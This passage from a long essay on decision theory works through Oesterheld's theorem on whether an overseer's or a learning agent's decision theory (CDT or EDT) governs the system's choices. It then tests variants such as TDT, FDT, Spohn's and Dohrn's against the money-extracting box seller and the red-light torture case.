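After the act, the overseer estimates how much utility history contains and pays that amount as the reward. Write U for this utility, a for the act, o for the observation and e for the private information. The overseer can make its estimate in two ways:

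EDT overseer: r = E[U | e, a, o]

CDT overseer: r = E[U | e, do(a), o]

The agent cares only about the reward R, and it too can follow either theory:

EDT agent: choose the act with the highest E[R | a]

CDT agent: choose the act with the highest E[R | do(a)]

Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that the first estimate is more accurate. For example, a two-boxer who has just taken both boxes expects to find $1,000, like everyone else. But the agent will choose its act with the overseer's reward scheme in mind, so an overseer that rewards it by the first estimate may teach it to choose as EDT recommends. Oesterheld assumes that a CDT overseer would rather have the agent choose well, so it rewards the agent by the second estimate even though it knows the first is more accurate.

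### Two versions of Newcomb's problem

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. In one version, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made. The overseer then knows the utility and sets the reward equal to it, whichever decision theory the overseer follows. The agent therefore chooses as it would if the money were its reward, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both.

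In the other version, somebody secretly spends the money on things the overseer values. The overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so it has to infer the payoff from that choice. An EDT overseer gives a larger reward for taking one box, and a CDT overseer gives a larger reward for taking both. The agent knows how each choice is rewarded and controls its own act, so it will pick the choice with the larger reward whether it follows CDT or EDT. For CDT, the table uses a credence of one half that the million is in the box.

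| Overseer judges by | Agent | Overseer | Expected reward for one box | Expected reward for two | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payoff | EDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| The payoff | EDT | CDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| The payoff | CDT | EDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes |
| The payoff | CDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes |
| The act | EDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
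| The act | EDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes |
| The act | CDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| The act | CDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two boxes |

Oesterheld proves that this pattern holds in general. The system as a whole follows the agent's decision theory if the overseer judges by observing the world, and the overseer's decision theory if the overseer judges only by the agent's act.

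Designers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer should therefore have it set the reward before it learns anything new about the world. Oesterheld notes that this makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, had already pointed out, without proof, that the overseer's theory would prevail in such a design.

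### The law of total expectation

Every case in the proof uses the law of total expectation:

E[ E[X | Y] ] = E[X].

Your present estimate of X equals the average of the estimates you might hold after learning Y, weighted by how likely you think each one is. So learning Y may change your estimate, but you can't expect it to raise or lower the estimate on average.

Suppose an agent has taken one box, so that the overseer's credence in the million is 0.9. The overseer is about to receive a signal about the contents that is right 80% of the time, whether the box is full or empty. It will read "full" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the million then becomes 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.973, and after "empty" it becomes 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692. The weighted average is

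0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9,

which is the credence the overseer started with.

The proof needs this law because the overseer knows more than the agent. When an EDT agent works for an EDT overseer, the agent has to average over everything the overseer might come to know:

E[R | a] = E[ E[U | e, a, o] | a ] = E[U | a].

The same argument works for a CDT agent with a CDT overseer if do(a) replaces a. Oesterheld points out that learning of an intervention isn't always like learning of an ordinary event, so applying the law here needs a justification. The law holds for every probability distribution, and the probabilities after an intervention form one.

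This argument doesn't depend on what the overseer observes. So when the agent and the overseer follow the same theory, the system follows it too, even if the overseer judges partly by the act and partly by the world. Oesterheld advises designers to give the agent and the overseer the same theory if they want the overseer to look at both the act and the world.

### What the other cases need

When the two theories differ and the overseer judges by the world, Oesterheld assumes two screening-off conditions:

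E[U | e, a, o] = E[U | e, o]

E[U | e, do(a), o] = E[U | e, o]

Once the overseer has its observation, neither learning of the act nor supposing an intervention on it changes the estimate. For an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, the proof then runs:

E[R | a] = Σ P(e, o | a) · E[U | e, do(a), o]

= Σ P(e, o | a) · E[U | e, a, o] (by the screening-off conditions)

= E[U | a] (by the law of total expectation)

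For a CDT agent with an EDT overseer, the same lines apply with a and do(a) exchanged.

Neither condition implies the other, because an act's causal effects and its value as evidence can cancel out. For example, suppose the predictor is 50.05% accurate and the overseer sees only the act. An EDT overseer then estimates $500,500 for taking one box and the same for taking two, so the act seems irrelevant. A CDT overseer's estimates still differ by $1,000. Satisfying the condition for EDT alone would not let us swap one estimate for the other.

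The two conditions are stricter than necessary. The proof uses them only to show that a CDT overseer and an EDT overseer would give the same reward. Suppose the overseer looks inside the opaque box but never sees the payoff. Its estimate of the payoff still depends on the act, since taking both boxes adds $1,000, so both conditions fail. But the contents and the act together determine the payoff, so either kind of overseer would give the same reward, and the agent's theory still determines what the agent does. The same is true if the overseer observes all the direct causes of the act. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) shows that once we know an act and its direct causes, it makes no difference whether somebody set the act from outside.

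An infallible predictor complicates the proof slightly. A CDT agent thinks it could take one box and find it empty, but an EDT overseer gives this combination probability zero and so has no conditional estimate for it. The proof therefore needs a further rule for what reward the overseer would give in that case. If the overseer sees the payoff, the obvious rule is to give a reward equal to it.

When the overseer judges only by the act, Oesterheld assumes instead that the observation adds nothing to what the overseer knows from the act and its private information. For an EDT agent with a CDT overseer, the proof is:

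E[R | a] = Σ P(e | a) · E[U | e, do(a)]

= Σ P(e | do(a)) · E[U | e, do(a)] (the private information is independent of the act)

= E[U | do(a)] (by the law of total expectation)

The middle step requires that the act neither influence the private information nor provide evidence about it.

Oesterheld shows that E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a] for a CDT agent, so the agent evaluates its acts exactly as an EDT agent would. This step uses the second rule of the do-calculus, a set of three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observations. Pearl (2012) calls the second rule "action/observation exchange" in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. Observing the act and intervening on it have the same implications for the reward if, once every arrow leaving the act is deleted, no route remains by which the act and the reward could be correlated. After this deletion in Oesterheld's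 graph, only the private information still has an arrow to the reward, and nothing connects it to the act. The step would fail if the act and the reward had a hidden common cause. Pearl proved the rule from the definition of an intervention, and *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) verifies it for a three-variable model.

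### When the overseer sees a little of both

Oesterheld treats judging by the world and judging by the act as extremes and expects real overseers to use both kinds of evidence. To calculate an intermediate case, suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent took and also receives the 80%-accurate signal about the opaque box.

When a CDT agent has an EDT overseer, the overseer's credence in the million will be 0.973 or 0.692 if the agent takes one box, and 0.308 or 0.027 if it takes two. The agent thinks both readings are equally likely whatever it does. It expects a reward of about $833,000 for one box and $168,000 for two, so it takes one box, as EDT recommends.

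When an EDT agent has a CDT overseer, the overseer's credence in the million will be 0.8 or 0.2, depending only on the signal. But the EDT agent thinks a reading of "full" has probability 0.74 if it takes one box and 0.26 if it takes both. It expects $644,000 for one box and $357,000 for two, so it also takes one box. This time the choice follows the agent's decision theory rather than the overseer's.

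Because the $1,000 is so small next to the million, the agent one-boxes at almost any signal accuracy between the extremes if either party treats the choice as evidence. The CDT agent would take both boxes only if the signal were right more than about 99.99% of the time, and the EDT agent only if the signal were right less than about 51.8% of the time. Neither party's theory determines the choice in general, and the payoffs can matter more than which party holds which theory.

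### What a variant has to preserve

Oesterheld claims in a single sentence that the results "can easily be generalized" to theories that modify the causal model or the conditional credences. In a footnote, Oesterheld adds that the model leaves out, for simplicity, correlations such as those between copies that run the same code. The results transfer directly, Oesterheld says, if we count these dependences as causal, as Yudkowsky and Spohn do. If we instead add non-causal links to the graph, as Poellinger does, the theorem needs new proofs, though Oesterheld expects the results to hold.

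Oesterheld also warns that the theorem is hard to extend to theories that don't compute an expected utility, because it relies on the law of total expectation. This affects ratificationism and Solomon's risk-averse form of CDT, for example, which change the decision rule. The variants all keep that rule, so the warning might seem not to apply to them.

We can test the claim by deriving a more general version of the theorem from the definitions. Let P_a be the probabilities that the agent's theory assigns supposing act a, and Q_a those that the overseer's theory assigns. Suppose each is an ordinary probability distribution over history, the observation and the private information, and both parties update by conditioning these distributions on new information.

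If the overseer judges by the world, the agent's theory prevails whenever P_a and Q_a give the same estimate of utility after every observation that the agent thinks possible. The agent can then replace the overseer's estimate with its own and apply the law of total expectation to P_a. If the overseer judges by the act, the reward depends only on the act and the private information. The overseer's theory then prevails whenever

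P_a(e) = Q_a(e) for every act a and every e.

The agent averages the overseer's estimates with the same weights the overseer would use, and the law applies to Q_a. Oesterheld's independence assumption and do-calculus rule are ways to ensure that these weights match for plain CDT and EDT.

### Adding nodes

Yudkowsky's logical node passes this test in the two versions of Newcomb's problem. Intervening on it leaves an ordinary probability distribution over the other variables. If the overseer sees the payoff, a TDT agent takes one box, as it does when it plays for itself. If the overseer follows TDT and sees only the act, the overseer rewards taking one box more than taking both, so even a plain CDT agent takes one. The logical node has arrows to the act and the prediction but not to the overseer's private information, so the agent and the overseer assign that information the same probabilities.

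This changes if the logical node also influences the private information. Suppose the overseer sees only the act but has privately received the signal about the opaque box. The node influences the prediction, the prediction determines the contents, and the contents influence the signal. For a TDT agent with a plain CDT overseer, the calculation is the same as for the EDT agent in the intermediate case, with $644,000 for one box and $357,000 for two. The theorem's second half fails because the agent takes one box, even though the overseer sees only the act and favours two-boxing.

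An overseer could acquire such information without anyone intending it. If its private standards come from a program that shares code with the agent, the logical node for that code has arrows to both the standards and the agent, which makes it the hidden common cause that the do-calculus step excludes.

FDT raises a further problem, because an FDT agent doesn't condition on what it observes. Oesterheld's model takes as given whatever both parties know, and leaves aside the difference between choosing an act and choosing a policy in advance. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the million, and the overseer knows this too. A CDT overseer, who judges the act once it is done, pays $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, but an FDT agent still takes only one. Both parties know that the box is full, but that fact depends on the agent's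 policy, so it works like private information that the logical node influences.

Spohn's variant also satisfies the more general version. His truncated reduction yields one ordinary probability distribution for each act. The shadow arrow from the act back to the prediction doesn't invalidate the proof, which doesn't depend on the order of events in time. The arrow can't create a loop either, since truncation removes every arrow into the act. The act therefore has no causes in the reduced graph, so conditioning on it is equivalent to intervening on it.

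The risk comes from the decision's other effects, such as the gestures and facial expressions Spohn mentions. If a human supervisor infers the agent's decision from these and uses it to set the reward, the reduced graph contains an arrow from the act to the supervisor's private information. The agent then expects that information to vary with its act, while an overseer using plain CDT doesn't.

Intervening on something still earlier can affect more things. Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* evaluates dispositions, and the education that produced an agent's disposition may also have shaped the overseer's standards. Fisher's variant also shows that the supposition has to guarantee the act. If 5% of agents disposed to take one box take both at the last moment, an overseer that sees only the act will reward some of them for two-boxing. The expected reward for the disposition to take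 one box is then 0.95 times the reward for one box plus 0.05 times the reward for two. This doesn't change which of the two dispositions scores higher if lapses are equally common in both directions, but it could if there were more than two acts or if lapses were more common in one direction.

Poellinger's non-causal links need a separate argument, as Oesterheld says. Oesterheld expects CDT to treat such links like arrows into the act, which CDT deletes, but Poellinger's rule keeps the link when the agent intervenes. The theorem can still hold for Poellinger's variant. Setting the act fixes the prediction, and the causal arrows then give an ordinary probability distribution for everything that follows. We can't cite the do-calculus here, because Pearl proved its rules for ordinary causal graphs. But if no link or arrow connects the act to the private information, the agent and the overseer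 assign that information the same probabilities, which is all that the more general version of the theorem requires.

### Fictive credences and new information

Dohrn's variant is harder to check, because the theorem depends on how the fictive credences change when the overseer learns something. For any fixed common credence q, Dohrn's formula gives an ordinary probability distribution for each act. If the agent and the overseer both start from q and update by Bayes' rule, the law of total expectation applies, and so does the theorem. If q is one half, a Dohrn overseer that sees only the act pays $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

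But *Egan and Agents* defines the default q as the average of the agent's conditional credences, and an overseer's conditional credences change when it learns something. When Coco makes two separate decisions, Dohrn has him update his real credences after the first and balance them again for the second. An overseer that follows this advice would average its conditional credences again after each piece of information.

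That is harmless, at least for the expected credence, if the information is independent of the act. Write C(F | aᵢ) for the original credences in the feature F, and suppose that each keeps the same weight in the average. By the law of total expectation, the expected value of each credence after the information arrives equals its original value, so the expected average doesn't change. For the expected utilities to be correct too, it is safest if the information also has no bearing on F. The private information in Oesterheld's graph meets both requirements, because nothing connects it to the act or to history. For instance, learning how much the supervisor dislikes each outcome doesn't change any of the credences in F.

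A signal about F is different because its readings are more likely after some acts than others. Dohrn's credences for Paul are 0.9 that he is a psychopath if he presses the button and 0.2 if he refrains, with an average of 0.55. The overseer now receives a signal, right 80% of the time, about whether Paul is a psychopath.

| Signal | Credence if he presses | Credence if he refrains | Average taken after the signal | 0.55 updated by Bayes' rule |
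|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Psychopath" | 0.973 | 0.5 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| "Not a psychopath" | 0.692 | 0.059 | 0.376 | 0.234 |

On a fictive credence of 0.55, the signal will read "psychopath" with probability 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.53. The expected value of the average taken after the signal is

0.53 × 0.736 + 0.47 × 0.376 = 0.567,

where the law requires 0.55. Updating 0.55 by Bayes' rule does give an expected value of 0.55.

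The difference is small but can change the choice. Suppose pressing is worth 56 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −44 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. Pressing is then worth 56 − 100q, which is 1 when q is 0.55. If the overseer averages again after the signal, the expected reward for pressing is about −0.7, so Paul will refrain, even though the theory he and the overseer both follow recommends pressing when it is applied once, without the signal.

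Paul could instead weight the two readings by his real credences, which make "psychopath" 74% likely if he presses and 32% likely if he refrains. The expected average is then 0.643 for pressing and 0.491 for refraining. This weighting is worse because his act again counts as evidence about F, which the fictive credences were meant to prevent.

This example doesn't refute Oesterheld's theorem, since the overseer judges partly by the act and partly by the signal. But for plain CDT and EDT, sharing a theory was enough for the agent and the overseer even in such intermediate cases. Dohrn's variant loses this guarantee if the overseer averages again.

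Choosing new weights can also break the theorem when the overseer judges only by the act. Dohrn allows an agent to give more weight to the higher credence when a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 200, and only the overseer knows whether Paul's death counts as a loss of 10 or of 190. Each is equally likely. The overseer uses the average of 0.55 if the loss is small and the cautious credence of 0.9 if it is large:

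| Loss if Paul dies | Value of pressing at 0.55 | Value of pressing with the chosen credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.5 | 84.5 (at 0.55) |
| 190 | −14.5 | −151 (at 0.9) |
| Expected value | 35 | −33.25 |

With a fixed credence of 0.55, Paul expects a reward of 35 for pressing, so he presses. If the credences are chosen after the private information arrives, he expects −33.25 and refrains. The private information is independent of the act and of whether Paul is a psychopath, so all of Oesterheld's assumptions about it hold. But the law of total expectation fails, because the overseer's estimates no longer come from a single probability distribution. Oesterheld's claim is therefore true of Dohrn's variant only if the overseer sets the weights in advance and, when information may depend on the act, updates the resulting credence instead of averaging again.

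### A checklist for any variant

1. Write down the variant's probabilities P_a for each act, and check that they form one ordinary probability distribution over everything the theorem mentions.
2. Check that supposing act a makes it certain that the agent does a.
3. Find out what the variant does with new information. The law of total expectation holds if it updates P_a by Bayes' rule, but may fail if it calculates new credences or chooses new weights.
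4. Look for facts that one party takes into account and the other ignores, such as observations that an FDT agent sets aside.
5. Trace every route from the new node to each variable that the proof treats as independent of the act. In Oesterheld's theorem this is the overseer's private information.
6. Restate each screening-off condition with the variant's own supposition in place of do(a), and check it again.
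7. If the graph contains non-causal links, replace every do-calculus step with a direct argument.

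## Checking whether arguments against CDT and EDT also hit the variants

Critics of CDT and EDT usually describe a case in which following the theory looks foolish and conclude that the theory is wrong. To check whether the same criticism applies to a variant, we have to rework the case with the variant's own probabilities. Two recent cases suit this well because each targets one of the plain theories and comes with exact numbers.

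### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes. Each costs $1, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no means of randomising that the seller can't foresee.

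Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 25% chance that it contains money. EDT therefore values a purchase at

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and recommends walking away. CDT uses the buyer's credences about yesterday's prediction, which are the same for every act. Let p₁ be the credence that the seller expected the buyer to take the first box, and p₂ the same for the second. The first box contains money with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ + p₂ can't exceed 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half. For that box, CDT expects a gain of at least

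0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

The CDT agent buys a box and loses 25 cents on average. Once it has paid, it agrees with the seller that its box is probably empty. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can complain that the predictor offered one-boxers a better choice. That complaint is weaker here, because the buyer could have left without losing anything.

The loss so far is only an average, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second version in which the loss is guaranteed. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday, but it can foresee that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. So CDT recommends paying the $0.20, although refusing both offers would cost nothing. An agent that used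 EDT on Monday but expected to use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the mistake is Tuesday's purchase.

### Replies open to causal decision theorists

The seller needs to predict a CDT agent only slightly better than a coin flip would, which makes it harder to object that nobody could predict one well enough. If she is right 51% of the time about which box the buyer takes, she can put $2.02 in the other box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, and the seller earns about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, mostly by exploiting people's habits. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

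Tossing a coin would help the buyer, but CDT never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two boxes. The seller can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so the CDT agent goes back to picking a box directly.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends a form of CDT on which an act must look best at the time of choice, not just before deliberation. No act passes this test here. Suppose the seller, when wrong, is equally likely to make either wrong prediction. A buyer who settles on the first box then thinks the second contains money with probability 0.875, and a buyer who settles on leaving thinks the same of both boxes. Schwarz's agent therefore remains undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.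 If she can foresee it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that not buying is still better than buying, though he could understand the view that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any option. That view gives no advice to a predictable computer program.

A more cautious rule works only for some credences. Solomon applies the risk-averse form of CDT to the Frustrater, a similar case in which the agent can take a safe $40 instead of choosing between two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the agent squares its chances of doing better than the worst outcome, the safe option can come out best. Under the same rule, the buyer values a box that has an even chance of containing money at −$1 + $3 × 0.5² = −$0.25, and declines. But a buyer who expects to decline should also expect the seller to have foreseen this. Each box then contains money with probability 0.875 and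 is worth about $1.30, so buying looks better again. Solomon notes the same limit in the Frustrater case, where the risky options become better if the agent is confident enough that the predictor foresaw the safe choice.

Causal decision theorists can also question whether a loss over several decisions counts against CDT. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box, and afterwards it recommends taking both. Few people regard that change as irrational, because the agent loses its influence over the prediction in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in their case the prediction has already been made by Monday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. CDT changes its advice only because Tuesday's act has become the present one. They also point out that the causal decision theorists' objection doesn't address the single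 sale.

### Buyers with an extra node

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that Spohn's and Poellinger's theories and FDT all decline to buy, as EDT does. They don't work through the graphs, and for Spohn's theory and FDT the claim needs a condition. Let t be the probability, on the variant's supposition that the buyer takes a particular box, that the seller predicted that purchase. Buying is then worth

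$3 × (1 − t) − $1,

which is negative only if t is above two thirds.

Yudkowsky's logical node meets this condition if the seller predicts by running or modelling the buyer's computation. Setting the node to "first box" makes it 75% likely that the seller predicted that choice and left the first box empty. The same holds for the second box, so either purchase has an expected value of −$0.25 under TDT and FDT, and a buyer who follows either theory declines.

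Suppose a gene inclines people towards the left or the right box, and the seller simply tested the buyer for it. The buyer doesn't know which form of the gene they have. The gene isn't downstream of the logical node, so the buyer uses the same credences about it for every output. The argument against CDT then applies unchanged, so at least one box seems worth $0.50 more than its price. If both boxes look equally good and the gene influences how the buyer breaks the tie, the seller makes her usual profit. Using the same credences for every output is also what allows a TDT agent to chew gum or smoke in the medical cases. An agent who ignores correlations that run through a gene when deciding whether to smoke can't consistently use them to avoid this seller.

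A weak dependence on the logical node doesn't stop a TDT agent from buying either, although it is enough for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the seller's accuracy comes mostly from the gene, so that setting the node raises the chance of a matching prediction only from 50% to 60%. Buying then seems to the agent to be worth $0.20, so it buys.

In Spohn's variant, whether the buyer buys depends on when it decides. If it decided before yesterday and the seller detected the decision, the truncated reduction has an arrow from the act to the prediction, t is 0.75, and the buyer declines. If it decides in front of the boxes, the truncated reduction has no such arrow, and the buyer buys.

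Spohn's agent is also exposed to the certain loss if it leaves Tuesday's decision until Tuesday. Spohn places the agent at the first decision node in its model and lets it predict acts that depend on later decisions. On Monday, the agent can therefore predict an average loss of $0.25 on Tuesday, and it will pay $0.20 to avoid it. If the agent decided about both days on Monday, it would avoid the certain loss, but it would still plan to buy a box because the prediction of its choice was made on Sunday.

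| Theory | Seller simulated the buyer before it decided | Seller detected a decision already made | Seller tested for a gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| EDT | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| TDT and FDT | Decline | Decline | Buy |
| Spohn's variant | Buy | Decline | Buy |
| Policy-based CDT | Decline | Decline | Buy, if the gene is not part of the policy |
| Dohrn's variant | Buy | Depends on how we read his test | Buy |

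An agent following Barnett's policy-based CDT declines in the first two columns because the buyer's policy was in place before the seller made her prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a different policy theory, which tells the agent to follow whatever plan CDT would have recommended committing to just before the first decision. An agent following that theory refuses Monday's offer but still buys on Tuesday, because on Monday it is already too late to affect the prediction. The theory's advice can also depend on trivial details, because the plan is chosen just before the first decision. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The theory recommends taking one box, but without the peppermint decision it would recommend taking two. Barnett avoids this by tying the policy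 to a physical object, such as the agent's source code, instead of to the first decision.

A buyer who follows Poellinger's theory declines the offer even without knowing how the seller makes the prediction, as long as a non-causal link connects the act to the prediction. As in Newcomb's problem, the model places the seller's errors in the step from the prediction to the contents of the boxes.

### Why Dohrn's buyer pays

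Neither Dohrn nor Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss this combination, but the result follows from the definitions. The buyer deliberates today, so it can't affect yesterday's prediction. Its credences about the prediction differ between the acts, and the prediction affects what each box is worth. These facts meet Dohrn's three conditions, so the buyer must use the same fictive distribution over the possible predictions for every act.

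By default, this is the average of the conditional distributions. If the seller's errors again fall evenly on the two wrong predictions, they are:

| If the buyer | Seller expected first box | Seller expected second box | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first box | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Takes the second box | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Declines | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
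| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

On the average, each box contains money with probability two thirds, so buying either box is worth 2/3 × $3 − $1 = $1. The buyer therefore expects to gain $1 from a deal that loses $0.25 on average.

Dohrn's allowance for caution doesn't help the buyer decline. The buyer would have to think that each box had at most a one-third chance of containing money. But under any single distribution the two probabilities add up to at least 1, just as they do for CDT, so a low probability for one box forces a high probability for the other. Paul's button case is different because only pressing is dangerous, so he can be cautious by having a high credence that he is a psychopath.

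Dohrn sometimes relies more on his explanation of how EDT misleads than on the three conditions, but the test still applies because that explanation fits this case too. If the seller expected the buyer to take the first box, the second contains $3 and EDT undervalues it. If she expected the second, EDT undervalues the first, and if she expected no purchase, it undervalues both. So the buyer, like Coco, knows that EDT will misjudge something whatever the prediction was. Yet here the supposedly misleading credences keep the buyer from losing money. Dohrn could correctly answer, as a two-boxer would, that a buyer who declines always leaves behind a box with $3 in it, but people who buy a box tend not to pick one that contains the money.

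There may be an exception when the seller detects a decision that the buyer has already made. When *Egan and Agents* motivates the test, it requires the feature to be independent of both the agent's choice and its decision procedure. The formal condition mentions only the act. If we require both kinds of independence, the test doesn't cover a buyer who decides before the seller makes her prediction, so that buyer keeps its ordinary credences and declines.

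Dohrn could also avoid the purchase by using every common distribution in the range between the conditional ones, an option he considered and rejected. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest something similar for CDT, in which the agent keeps several distributions and judges each act by the one that is worst for it. Under this rule each box has a worst-case value of −$0.25, so the buyer declines. The rule also gives the answers Dohrn wants for Coco, for Paul and in Newcomb's problem. But ranking acts by their worst expected value is a new rule, so the result would no longer be a variant of EDT in the sense used here.

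### Paying to see more red lights

The case against EDT also involves paying for nothing. David Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", meaning that its followers choose acts for the good news they bring instead of the good they do. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him but think that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because FDT also takes one box and doesn't choose acts for their news value. They therefore look for a case in which EDT gives plainly bad advice and FDT doesn't give the same advice.

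A criminal organisation abducts John and tosses a fair coin. His captors will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each. After heads, the light is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%, and after tails the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to be red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is sure that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

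Paying can't affect the coin. But if John is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are ones he paid for, and those are weaker evidence of tails. To calculate the effect, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. Imagine 2,000 people in John's position who never pay and 2,000 who always pay on seeing red, with the first coin landing heads for half of each group:

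| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| See a dim red light after tails | 900 of 1,000 | 945 of 1,000 |
| See a dim red light after heads | 100 of 1,000 | 145 of 1,000 |
| Chance of torture, given a dim red light | 90% | 86.7% |
| Chance of torture overall | 50% | 50% |

If John sees a dim red light, his credence in torture is 0.9 conditional on refusing and about 0.867 conditional on paying. EDT therefore recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him, even if he ends up paying twice. Paying only makes the red light weaker evidence of torture.

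The difference in brightness avoids a dispute about memory loss. Without it, John might have the same experience twice, and some philosophers would say that he learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in torture is about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so EDT recommends not paying. With it, he can't have the same experience twice, and Isaacs and Levinstein say that all the major views support their figures.

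Two standard defences of EDT fail here. The first, that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, has no parallel in John's cell, where those who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and they end up with less money. The second, the tickle defence, fails because the correlation comes from what John actually does on seeing red, not from a desire he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that requiring choices to be ratifiable would probably change EDT's advice, but EDT with that requirement would be a different rule.

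### The variants in John's cell

Isaacs and Levinstein's formula for FDT matches their formula for CDT, except that the fixed credences are about whatever is upstream of the agent's decision procedure. The coin is upstream of both John's act and his procedure, so John should refuse to pay according to both CDT and FDT.

For a theory with a logical node, whether John pays depends on whether he conditions on the light before or after intervening on the node. His computation may already have run in the first round, so the light he sees now may be red because he paid, which would put it downstream of the node. If he first uses the light to update his credence in tails and then intervenes, that credence is the same for both outputs, and he keeps his money. If he intervenes first and then conditions on the light, he gets EDT's figures of 0.867 and 0.9, and pays. TDT's steps put conditioning first,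 so a TDT agent refuses. But under the usual reading of Pearl's notation, the compact formula p(w | s, do(L = a)) conditions after the intervention, so the agent pays if s includes the red light. The order doesn't matter for a CDT agent, since it intervenes only on its present act, which comes after the light.

FDT's own formula leaves out the observation, so the question doesn't arise. The chance of torture is then 50% for both outputs, while paying whenever the light is red costs John $1.09 on average. The updateless form of EDT that MacDermott and colleagues proposed avoids the objection for the same reason. Its agent conditions on its decision rule and ignores what it has seen, and John's rule is no evidence about a fair coin. So the case counts against combining evidence from the act with evidence from the light, which an evidential theory doesn't have to do.

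Spohn's variant also recommends refusing. John's decision causes his act and perhaps a later red light, but not the coin toss, so the truncated reduction adds no arrow from the act to the coin. Spohn's procedure assumes that the agent knows it is at the first decision node, which John doesn't know. We can still apply the procedure to each round separately and weight the results by John's present credences about which round it is. Paying loses money in both rounds, so the recommendation is the same whatever the weights.

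For Dohrn, the coin has the same role as Coco's pre-migrainous state. It is independent of John's act, his credence in tails differs between the acts, and it matters greatly to him. If John uses the average of the two credences, about 0.883, or any other single credence for both acts, paying leaves the chance of torture unchanged and costs at least $1, so he refuses. The variant that recommends buying from the seller therefore avoids the objection from John's case, and it does both because it doesn't let the act count as evidence about something already settled.

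### What one case can settle

Weatherson (2024) warns in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of decision theories, someone can find a case in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly note that a problem could simply reward people for using a particular theory. They think their seller case is a stronger objection because the agent accepts the loss when it could walk away for free.

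That doesn't make their argument decisive between CDT and its variants, because we can adapt the seller to the variant. If a variant holds fixed across acts some factor that helps to predict the agent's choice, a seller who fills the boxes based on that factor alone can profit from an agent that follows the variant. The calculation is the same as for CDT. The factor may be a gene for TDT, and a simulation that the seller ran before the agent decided for Spohn's variant. EDT is safe from all these sellers because it holds no such factor fixed, but that is also why it pays in John's cell.

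An agent who follows the updateless form of EDT avoids both losses. The agent declines to buy, because their decision rule is evidence about the seller's prediction, and refuses to pay for red lights. But the agent still gives up smoking if the gene influences people's decision rules. Neither case gives people who think the smoker should smoke any reason to accept this.

Working through a case can show that a particular objection fails against a variant, as Isaacs and Levinstein's objection does against Spohn's variant, but not that the variant's model is accurate. For example, Spohn's buyer avoids the seller only if it had made up its mind before she made her prediction, and we can't work out from the calculations whether it had.

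## Extending the variants to sequences, learning and games

Most of the cases so far involve one agent making one choice. An agent that makes several choices must decide whether to suppose only its next act or also everything it will do later. An agent that learns from experience estimates the value of its acts from past rewards instead of calculating it from a graph. In a game, another player is also deciding, so the players' credences about each other must be consistent.

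### Supposing one act or a whole policy

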